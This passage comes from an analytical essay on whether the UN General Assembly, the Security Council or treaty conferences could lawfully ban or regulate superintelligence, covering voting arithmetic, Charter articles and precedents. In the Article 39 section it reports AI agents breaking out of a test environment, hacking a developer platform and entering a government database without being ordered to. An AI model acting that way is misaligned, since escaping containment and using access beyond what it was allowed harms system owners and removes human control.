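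The Assembly might achieve more by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion than by passing a declaration. In 2023 it asked the Court, by consensus, what states owe one another on climate change. In 2025 the Court answered unanimously that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state may break this duty by failing to regulate private companies. Nobody has tested whether a similar duty covers dangerous AI. If it does, international law limits the building of superintelligence, and governments that allow it without precautions may already be in breach. The Assembly could put this question to the Court by a majority vote, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request.

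A recommendation may also carry some weight by itself. In 1955 Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge of the Court, argued that a state must at least consider the Assembly's recommendations in good faith, and that a state that repeatedly disregards them may eventually be acting illegally, not just improperly. He was writing about South Africa, which governed another territory under international supervision. The United States has accepted no such supervision over its companies' training of AI models, so the argument applies to it less strongly.

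### One state, one vote

Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India has more than 1.4 billion, and each has one vote. On the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 129 least populous members have about 720 million people, under 9% of humanity, but they could carry a two-thirds vote even if the other 64 members all voted against. Blocking a resolution that needs two thirds is easier. If everyone voted, 65 states would be enough, and the 65 smallest have about 1% of the world's population.

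Such a coalition is unlikely to form, since it would have to include Israel, Cuba, Belarus and Sweden. But the figures support Christiano's objection that deciding by a majority of states makes individuals unequal. Giving populous states more votes would require amending the Charter.

Defenders of equal voting can say that it protects small countries from large ones, and that a country without AI laboratories has less reason to favour a race. But such a country may have other reasons to vote as a richer country wishes. The economists Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele, in *Does US aid buy UN General Assembly votes?* (2008), concluded from three decades of data that some kinds of American aid bought votes, and that budget support and grants were the most effective. A vote on superintelligence would matter much more to the countries with laboratories than most Assembly votes do,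 so they would have good reason to spend more on it.

Counting populations also assumes that each government speaks for its people. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates political systems, reported in 2025 that 72% of the world's population lived under autocracies. India, whose government rejects the classification, accounts for a large part of this figure, but the share is more than half even without it. On Buchanan and Keohane's view of governments that violate their citizens' rights, China's vote would add nothing to a resolution's moral standing. But ignoring that vote would still leave China's 1.4 billion people unrepresented, because it would only remove the one official who claims to speak for them.

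Whether an unelected government's vote represents its people may depend on what the vote is about. An autocrat would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so his vote to prevent one probably serves his people even though they did not choose him. His vote on who should control a superintelligence is less likely to serve them, because he might want one in order to watch his citizens and stay in power. Unelected governments therefore represent their people better on forbidding superintelligence than on permitting it.

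Who holds a seat can be a political question. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the Assembly left Afghanistan's seat for years with diplomats from the fallen republic, which no longer ruled the country. In democracies, foreign ministries usually tell delegates how to vote, and few parliaments debate the votes beforehand. Dahl's complaint that citizens have little control over foreign policy applies to these votes.

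### What the Assembly has done about AI

The Assembly began with broad agreement on AI. In March 2024 it adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote (Mishra 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). That July it unanimously adopted a Chinese text on helping developing countries share in the technology, which the South China Morning Post reported had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. Both texts are easy to support because neither asks a government to stop doing anything.

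In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, whose rules are in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so they may estimate the danger of superintelligence but not tell governments to forbid it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of at most two days where governments, companies and others discuss the subject. In 2027 its chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for international AI governance.

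The resolution limits both bodies to the non-military domain. That limit suits a discussion of AI in schools or hospitals, but a system able to disempower humanity would be a military matter whoever built it. The Assembly is due to review the panel and the Dialogue in the session that begins in September 2027, and may reconsider whether they should continue.

The resolution passed by consensus, and Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said that this sent "a strong signal to the world", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, whose terms began in February 2026. The United Nations recorded 117 votes for the list and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", the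 American delegate said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. She also objected to the influence of authoritarian governments and to how the UN had chosen the members. The panel can only report, and nobody had asked the United States to cede authority to it. Since the United States voted against even this panel, it is unlikely to accept a body with the power to decide.

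The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel presented a preliminary report. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), who campaign for AI rules based on human rights, say in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report made an urgent case for guardrails. The findings they pick out are human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. These are mostly harms that AI already does, and a government could act on all of them without taking a position on superintelligence.

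The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents with no formal power, had already brought the larger danger to the Assembly's attention. In 2025 it published *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by an expert panel led by the futures researcher Jerome Glenn. The panel included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people across most mental work, a lower bar than superintelligence, but the panel was worried about losing control of such systems and about what they might become. It urged the Assembly to hold a special session. It also proposed an early-warning observatory, an international scheme to certify systems as safe, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. The Assembly's resolution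 of August 2025 contained none of these.

On 24 November 2026, António Guterres called for a multilateral framework and told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year, Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), but his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to press for it. He did not propose a ban on superintelligence, and a secretary-general cannot make governments negotiate.

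### The vote of November 2026

That same week the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft on the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, it also stresses the importance of preventing a handful of companies and states from monopolizing AI.

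It would be wrong to count the 57 as opponents of international control. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports delegates' reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. In September, some of these governments had also called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. The 79 were not voting to restrain anybody either. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

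Accounts of the abstentions differ. The Russian newspaper Kommersant and others give 42, a figure that seems to come from Russia's mission to the UN, while EconoTimes gives 47 and cites a UN press release. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution approved at the same time, so one figure may be a copying error. But 47 would mean that 183 states took part, which is close to the turnout on the trade text and on a text about dust storms. The UN's own list of votes would settle this, but it tends to come out later. The previous session's list, the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025), is dated 9 December.

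The difference does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count. The 79 votes in favour were 58% of the 136 cast, enough for the simple majority a committee needs. With the same votes, the draft would fail in the full Assembly if members treated it as an important question requiring two thirds, but they seldom do this with economic texts. The final vote was due at a plenary meeting in December 2026. The plenary usually confirms what the committee has approved, since all 193 members sit on both.

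Counting people instead of states makes the majority look stronger. Nakanune, a Russian news site, lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Iran among the states in favour. Together with Russia and Mexico, they have about 3.6 billion people, or 43% of humanity. The opponents that EconoTimes names have about 1.1 billion, counting the whole European Union. But most of the 3.6 billion live under governments that V-Dem calls autocratic, and most of the opponents are democracies. On Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the opponents therefore carry more moral weight, even though they represent fewer people. The vote also divided the two countries with the leading laboratories.

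### The Assembly against the four tests

The Assembly's mandate allows it to debate and adopt a verdict on superintelligence, but only as a recommendation that would not legally bind everyone. The vote would still matter politically, and might in time help form a customary rule. For such a rule to form, the United States and China would have to support the vote or at least not object, as they did with the uncontroversial resolutions of 2024. If the two had already agreed to a halt, they would need the Assembly mainly to persuade everyone else that it was not a private bargain, rather than to stop their own laboratories.

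The Assembly is better than any other existing body at letting governments be heard, but it does much worse at counting people equally. This benefits small states and unelected governments. The Assembly comes close to satisfying the all-affected principle only if governments count as speaking for their people.

The General Assembly has almost no way to make states comply with its resolutions. The driftnet moratorium held because a powerful country threatened to restrict access to its market, while the cloning declaration, which had no such support, changed little. In late 2025 a committee of the Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a text on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents included France, Russia and North Korea, all of which have nuclear weapons.

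The Assembly is more accountable than its critics tend to admit, at least in the information it makes public. It debates in public, and when it takes a recorded vote, anyone can look up how each country voted. When it adopts a resolution without a vote, there is no such record, and a government can let the resolution through with no intention of following it. Governments are even less likely to be penalized for their votes. Voters can in theory punish their government for its vote, but few would know how it voted, and people living under an autocracy cannot vote it out. If the Assembly recommended that states permit superintelligence and the result was a disaster, no member would have broken any rule by voting for the recommendation.

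## The Security Council: binding decisions by fifteen states, five with a veto

The Security Council can give orders that every UN member has a legal duty to carry out, provided at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favor and no permanent member votes against. For decades the Council aimed such orders at particular governments, as when it forbade trade with Iraq after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Since 2001 it has also ordered all states to change their laws. No other existing body could forbid superintelligence everywhere without a new treaty.

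### A draft resolution, article by article

Imagine that a member of the Council put forward this text:

1. The Council determines that the building of superintelligence by anyone is a threat to international peace and security.
2. Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council decides that no state shall build superintelligence, and that every state shall make it a crime for anyone in its territory to do so.
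3. The Council decides that every state shall report to it within 90 days on the laws it has passed.

Chapter VII is the part of the Charter that deals with threats to peace, and the Council's strongest powers come from it.

The sponsors of a resolution would start from Article 24, under which UN members give the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The resolution must therefore concern peace and security. A government might object that what its companies build is a domestic matter, but the Charter's protection of domestic matters has an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice whether the Council had exceeded its powers, but the Court's opinion would be advisory, and the resolution would stay in force in the meantime.

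Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Whether a text is a decision depends largely on its wording. The Court held in 1971 that one must look at the language, the debates and the Charter articles the Council relied on. If the sponsors replaced "decides" with "calls upon" to win votes, they would probably end up with a recommendation. Governments use these differences in disputes. Pakistan regularly cites decades-old resolutions on Kashmir. NDTV's *India Rebukes Pakistan At UN* (2026) reports that India's ambassador contrasted Chapter VII resolutions with those under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and said nobody should assume the latter stay relevant indefinitely. Article 25 covers only UN members, and Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, is not one.

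Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and none against from the permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). Abstentions have long not counted as vetoes, a practice the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. The United States could therefore let a resolution on superintelligence pass without supporting it, and would then have the same duty to obey as everyone else. A state must abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but this rule does not extend to Chapter VII, so a Council member could vote on whether to close a laboratory in its own territory. No court can overturn a veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each one, which may embarrass the government concerned but does not change the result.

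The veto also makes an order hard to end. A resolution with no expiry date stays in force until the Council adopts another to end it, which any permanent member can veto. If the Council banned superintelligence until it was safe, and four of the five permanent members later agreed that it was, the fifth could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If the ban had an expiry date, any permanent member could instead end it by vetoing its renewal.

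Before the Council can use Chapter VII measures, it must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat, and the Council has read the word broadly. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. But in 2021 Russia vetoed a much milder text on the security effects of climate change, which twelve members supported.

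Unlike Ebola, superintelligence does not exist yet. This need not defeat the case, since a threat is something that has not happened yet, but the sponsors would need evidence, and some is available. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The UN's scientific panel had just described how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. So an AI system built in one country can break into computers elsewhere without anybody ordering it to. This falls well short of showing that a far more capable system would endanger the peace, and governments could reasonably disagree about that. Trump, for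 example, had called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax, as Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reported. The Center's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) calls the bearing of AI on Article 39 "underdeveloped" and adds that the founders designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct others can trace to them.

The order to pass laws would rest on Article 41, which allows measures short of force. Its examples include cutting trade and communications, but the Council can order other measures. Superintelligence would be hard to define in such a law because nobody has built it. A state could pass the law and still let its laboratories build ever larger models, none of which was yet superintelligence. The Council would therefore also have to forbid earlier steps, such as training above a certain scale, and diplomats would then be setting technical thresholds.

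If the Council thought such measures inadequate, Article 42 would let it turn to force. It has no army because the founders expected members to provide troops by special agreement, and no state ever concluded one. The Council instead authorises willing states to act, as it did in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The draft above does not authorise force, and its sponsors would be wise to say so explicitly, because in 2003 the United States and Britain claimed that earlier resolutions entitled them to invade Iraq, and most governments disagreed.

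Article 103 gives duties under the UN Charter priority over those under any other international agreement. If the Council ordered a country to stop supplying a laboratory, the country could rely on this rule to answer a complaint under a trade treaty. A recommendation from the General Assembly would probably not give it that protection. The International Court of Justice applied the rule in 1992, when Libya argued that an aviation treaty let it try two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. The judges declined to shield Libya from the Council's order to hand them over.

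Article 103 does not rank the Council above national constitutions. American courts do not enforce the Council's resolutions directly, and the 1945 statute that lets the president carry out its sanctions covers economic relations with foreign countries. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law before the government could close a laboratory in California under the resolution.

### Rules for every state at once

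The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. Much of the text came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified, so governments that had never accepted the treaty immediately acquired many of its duties. The resolution did not define terrorism, and some governments used the laws they passed under it against political opponents. It also had no end date. Global Issues' *Ambassadors mark 9/11 with counter-terrorism push on AI and drones* (2026) reports that the Council met in September 2026 to review the counter-terrorism machinery it had built on the resolution.

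Resolution 1540, of April 2004, is a closer model for superintelligence because it concerns private parties and a dangerous technology. It followed the exposure of a smuggling network, run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, that sold nuclear equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Council ordered all states to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials for them. But the resolution defined a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so a company working under a government licence would arguably fall outside it. The permanent members also kept their own arsenals.

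The German lawyer Stefan Talmon argued in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) that these resolutions were legislation because they imposed general duties on all states and did not concern a particular conflict. He thought the Council could lawfully legislate, but only against threats to the peace and only with proportionate rules. He also thought the rules would work only if they reflected what states in general wanted.

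Critics reply that the Charter empowers the Council to respond to particular emergencies and leaves law-making to treaties. In the debate on resolution 1540, India warned that legislation by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, which held an elected seat, objected that fifteen states were not a representative body, but it voted for the resolution.

Practice since then supports Talmon. Nearly every government reported to the Council's committees, though many were slow to pass or enforce the laws, and hardly any claimed that the orders were void. But most governments wanted these rules, or at least did not mind them, and the permanent members already followed most of them. A ban on superintelligence would fall hardest on lawful businesses in the United States and China. It would also be harder to defend as proportionate, because the same research might yield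 medicines. A postponement with a fixed review date would be easier to defend on that ground than a permanent ban.

### What courts have held

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of murder and torture, argued that the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had no right to try him because the Council had no power to create a criminal court. In 1995 the tribunal's appeal judges agreed to consider the point, although their own positions depended on the Council's decision. They held that the Council is subject to law and must act within the purposes and principles of the Charter, but that within those limits it has wide discretion to decide what threatens the peace and how to respond. They found that it could set up a court under Article 41.

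Tadić lost, and a ban on superintelligence would probably be upheld on the same reasoning. But the judges did not have to decide how broadly to define a threat, because there was obviously a war in Yugoslavia.

The other leading case had the opposite result. In October 2001 a Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of supporters of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets without showing him the evidence. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008 because it violated his rights to property, a hearing and judicial review. The court reviewed only the European law that carried out the Council's resolution, claiming no power over the resolution itself, and held that no international obligation could excuse that law from respecting basic rights. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests from people on the list.

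A general prohibition on superintelligence would be less vulnerable to a challenge like *Kadi* than a blacklist would. The judges in that case objected to penalising a named man who had no chance to answer, not to a ban on funding terrorism. The same objection would apply if the Council blacklisted companies and engineers and froze their money on evidence that intelligence agencies would not show to a court.

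Governments can also refuse to carry out the Council's decisions. Members promise in Article 25 to carry them out "in accordance with the present Charter", and some lawyers read this to mean that an unlawful decision does not bind them. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop applying the sanctions on Libya from September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial of the Lockerbie suspects in a neutral country. The two governments accepted such a trial in August.

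### Whether members consented in advance

The moral case for the Council's authority is that every member state agreed to it. Article 25 and the veto were both in the Charter when each of the 193 UN members joined. Nobody can foresee every danger, so they gave the Council a general power and promised to accept its decisions. On this argument, a state has consented to a Council ban on superintelligence even if it opposes the ban or has no seat from which to vote on it.

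The age of the Charter alone is a poor reason to say that governments' consent to it does not cover superintelligence. They signed it in June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test, and none of them was thinking about computers that could outdo people. But the drafters left "threat to the peace" undefined, which allowed the Council to deal with dangers they had not imagined, and nobody now argues that nuclear weapons are outside its remit because most signatories had not heard of them.

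It is harder to show that member states agreed to let the Council legislate. At the founding conference in San Francisco, the Philippines proposed that the General Assembly should make binding rules of international law, if a majority of the Security Council approved them. The delegates rejected this by 26 votes to 1. They probably did not think they had given the same power to the Council alone.

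Most of today's UN members were not at the San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter. Much of Asia and nearly all of Africa were then under colonial rule, and their governments joined on independence, when a UN seat was the accepted proof of being a state. The Charter has no clause on leaving, and Indonesia, which announced its withdrawal in 1965, was back the next year. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak state's decision to join the WTO is poor evidence of approval when staying out would do it so much harm. Their argument applies at least as strongly to the UN.

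The veto raises a different problem, because members did not all consent to the same thing. The five permanent members can withhold consent from each decision, while the other 188 consented once and must accept whatever the Council decides. This arrangement fails Christiano's requirement that states negotiate as equals. The 188 cannot change it by themselves, because all five must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

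The veto has a serious defence. Without it the great powers would not have joined, and an organisation that tried to coerce a nuclear power might start the kind of war it exists to prevent. A ban on superintelligence that passed the Council would also have the support, or at least the acquiescence, of the United States and China, which would have to carry out most of it. But Russia, which has no leading AI laboratory, could block a ban that the United States and China had agreed on, or demand something unrelated in return for letting it pass.

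### The meeting of 23 September 2026

Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. In September 2025 David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told members that superintelligence was "on the horizon", in a speech published as *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*. That December, at Slovenia's initiative, members pledged in a statement to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work, as the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes. The pledge does not require any state to act.

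In September 2026 France held the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly, and called the first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It was a briefing, with no vote and no resolution, as Benin Web TV's *À l’ONU, OpenAI et Anthropic alertent sur une IA* notes. Four people from outside government spoke, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what they asked for:

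- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing of the most advanced models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what systems can do and how risky they are, together with fast reporting of incidents. He said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe.
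- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways for states to verify them.
- Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do, and warned against letting fear drive decisions.

Of the requests, licensing comes closest to a decision on superintelligence, since it would amount to conditional permission. None of the four is reported to have asked the Council to forbid superintelligence or to use Chapter VII. Amodei did say that the risks were grave enough to be a matter for the Council and not only for economics or technology ministries, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

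France agreed. It argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules under the UN. A European diplomat told Reuters that these issues fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The diplomat worried that algorithms reacting to one another might one day start a war, a much more familiar kind of threat to the peace than superintelligence.

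Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore such warnings from the people building the technology. In his speech, published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he asked for testing, openness from companies and better defences. But he tied work on global principles and standards to Britain's coming presidency of the G20, whose decisions are not binding. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said countries should give equal weight to development and security, and called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to The Indian Express.

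Russia objected to the forum. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states dominated the Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach on everyone, while Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats to be properly heard. He wanted governments to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks in the UN's body on information security and to leave military AI to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. The complaint about seats is fair, though Russia itself has a permanent one. Russia also benefits from talks that proceed by consensus, because they give it something close to a veto.

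The American refusal went further. Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in the Council or anywhere else. According to MeriTalk, he objected on democratic grounds, saying that Americans' representatives would make rules for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He also argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, so the Council should stick to helping countries share good practice. Xinhua reported in Chinese that he did not accept the speed of progress as a reason to pause.

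The objection that the Council's diplomats do not understand these systems has some force. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, answers that governments could give a new international body its own technical experts and a budget. The objection is also awkward for a government that wants to press ahead, because the companies do not fully understand the systems either. The United States has sometimes accepted rules from the Council, and President George W. Bush asked for what became resolution 1540 in a 2003 speech to the General Assembly. It seems to object mainly to rules that would bind its own companies, which is a more ordinary position than a general defence of sovereignty and probably a firmer one.

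Other members had narrower doubts, and many said that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN bodies, according to the same IPS Journal article. The article argues that the peace and security mandate made the discussion too narrow, leaving out jobs and inequality, and complains that no woman and nobody from civil society spoke. The Center on International Cooperation concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough to create even a dedicated committee on AI. A modest step followed when a new informal group of experts on technology met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (2026).

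### Enforcing the order against a permanent member

Even if the United States let the draft resolution pass, the Council could not force it to comply, because sanctions for breaking the order would need a further decision, which the United States could veto. It did something similar after the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that it had acted illegally in supporting rebels and mining harbours in Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

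American companies would have the same protection. The Council can freeze the assets of private firms and people, but the committees that draw up its sanctions lists work by consensus, so the American delegate could keep OpenAI or Anthropic off them, and China's delegate could do the same for a Chinese laboratory. Inspectors would not solve this, because their reports of cheating, like those the IAEA can send to the Council, would go to the same fifteen governments.

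A permanent member can also end existing monitoring. From 2009 a panel of experts tracked how states applied the Council's sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024, while the panel was investigating reports of arms transfers from North Korea to Russia, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. The sanctions stayed in force, but the Council lost its main source of information on who was breaking them.

Diplomats have found one way to let a veto impose a measure instead of blocking it. When the Council agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran, it provided that they would return 30 days after a complaint by a party to the nuclear deal, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one could restore the sanctions over the objections of the other four. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and Russia and China declared the result void.

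A resolution on superintelligence could include a similar mechanism, with penalties that take effect unless the Council stops them. But the United States and China would have to accept it at the outset, knowing that others might use it against them, and the Iranian case suggests that a permanent member could still ignore the outcome. The Council could enforce the ban much more effectively against most other countries, because few governments could keep a large laboratory supplied with chips if the United States and China both wanted the ban to hold.

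### The Council against the four tests

The Council has the strongest mandate of any existing body. It could bind all 193 UN members in a single vote, and resolutions 1373 and 1540 make it likely, though not certain, that it could do so through a general law. The mandate suits a ban or postponement better than permission, because Chapter VII exists to remove threats and it is hard to see how the Council could use it to give anybody a right to build superintelligence.

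The Council represents the world poorly by almost any measure. As the Stimson Center observes, its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat, and India, the most populous country, had no seat of any kind in 2026. By UN estimates, the fifteen members that year had roughly 30% of the world's population, more than half of it in China. The ten elected members together had less than 6% of the world's population.

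The Council can secure compliance from most states, but not from the United States or China, whose laboratories matter most. On Raz's account, it therefore has a good claim to authority over a middle-ranking country that might otherwise host a runaway project, but hardly any over those two unless they choose to cooperate. If they did, a resolution could quickly make their agreement binding on all other states, which would have had very little say in it.

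Accountability is weak too. Members do much of their bargaining in private consultations. The Council sends the General Assembly a yearly report, but the Assembly cannot dismiss a permanent member, and elected members must leave after two years regardless of their conduct. No court can annul a resolution. A government that vetoed a ban to protect its own companies could expect a debate in the Assembly within ten working days but no penalty.

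## Conferences of treaty parties: authority that rests on each state's consent

UN members gave the Security Council a general power when they joined, and they have no easy way to take it back. A treaty on a single subject commits them to less. The states that join such a treaty usually meet every year or two as a conference of the parties. The yearly UN climate summits are the best-known example. A conference normally has a small secretariat and no police. Its authority comes from the consent of its member states, so what it can require of a state depends on what that state agreed to when it joined.

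### Four ways to make a rule

Most conferences work by consensus, adopting a text if no party formally objects. One government can therefore block a decision, though chairs occasionally override an objection. At the 2010 climate summit in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared a package of decisions adopted despite Bolivia's objection, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. Even when adopted, many conference decisions create no legal duty.

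A conference usually has to amend the treaty to add a legal duty. The parties adopt the amendment, but it binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 the parties to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) met in Kigali and agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. The amendment took effect in 2019, but it did not bind the United States until after the Senate approved it in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27.

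A quicker method is for the parties to adopt a rule that binds every party that does not object before a deadline. The Montreal Protocol uses this method for its list of products that parties may not import from non-parties, such as refrigerators containing banned chemicals. The same method produced the moratorium on commercial whaling, one of the closest precedents for a treaty body postponing a whole activity. The International Whaling Commission, made up of the parties to a 1946 treaty, voted for the moratorium in 1982 by 25 to 7, and members had 90 days to object. Four whaling countries objected: Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Japan later withdrew its objection under American pressure. Norway kept its objection, and Norwegian boats still legally kill hundreds of whales a year.

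Very few treaties let a majority bind a state that voted no and still objects. The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of one that does.

### How the ozone treaty binds a state that votes no

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties change the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, through what it calls adjustments. If several governments want an earlier end date for a solvent, for example, the secretariat must send their proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting. The parties must base their decision on the treaty's regular scientific and economic assessments and make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they may vote.

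Each party has one vote, and abstentions do not count. The adjustment needs two thirds of all votes cast, as well as separate majorities among the developing countries that qualify for special terms under Article 5 and among the other parties. If 150 of these developing countries and 45 other parties voted, two thirds would be 130 votes. The developing countries could supply all 130, but the adjustment would still fail unless at least 23 of the other parties also voted for it. If all 45 other parties and 76 of the developing countries voted yes, the adjustment would have both majorities but fall nine votes short of two thirds.

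The UN Secretary-General then notifies the parties. Unless the decision sets another date, the adjustment binds all of them six months after that notice, including those that voted against it. No party can opt out by objecting or refusing to ratify. For example, the parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) states that most of them would enter into force "for all Parties" on 5 August 1996. An earlier set, adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992, took about ten months to enter into force, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Withdrawing from the treaty requires a year's notice, so an outvoted government that gave notice on the day of the vote would probably still have to obey the adjustment for a few months.

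The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted every adjustment by consensus, without a vote, perhaps because a government that expects to lose a vote gains little by holding out. They still tightened the treaty substantially. The 1987 text required richer countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. By 1992 the parties had moved to a complete phase-out by the start of 1996, with developing countries following by 2010.

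The treaty's terms suggest some reasons why governments accepted majority rule, though any explanation is partly inference. In 1987 the power covered only five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, so a government could see exactly which industries it was exposing to majority decisions. Under Article 2(10), adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state may decline to ratify.

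The voting rule also protected the states with the most to lose. In the original text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so many small users could not outvote the large ones. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced this with the two separate majorities and set up a fund to cover the extra costs that developing countries agreed with donors. Those countries already had ten extra years to comply.

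Staying out of the Montreal Protocol was also expensive, because parties had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties. Companies that made CFCs could expect to sell the replacements. An AI company barred from building superintelligence could offer only less capable AI instead, though that is already a large business.

### Autonomous weapons and the price of consensus

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is meant to ban or limit weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its separate protocols deal with mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Before their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not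 on whether it should be binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Campaigners counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument halfway through the week (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were parties, they made up 77% of the membership, more than the two thirds that the ozone treaty would require. The conference instead gave the experts two more years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

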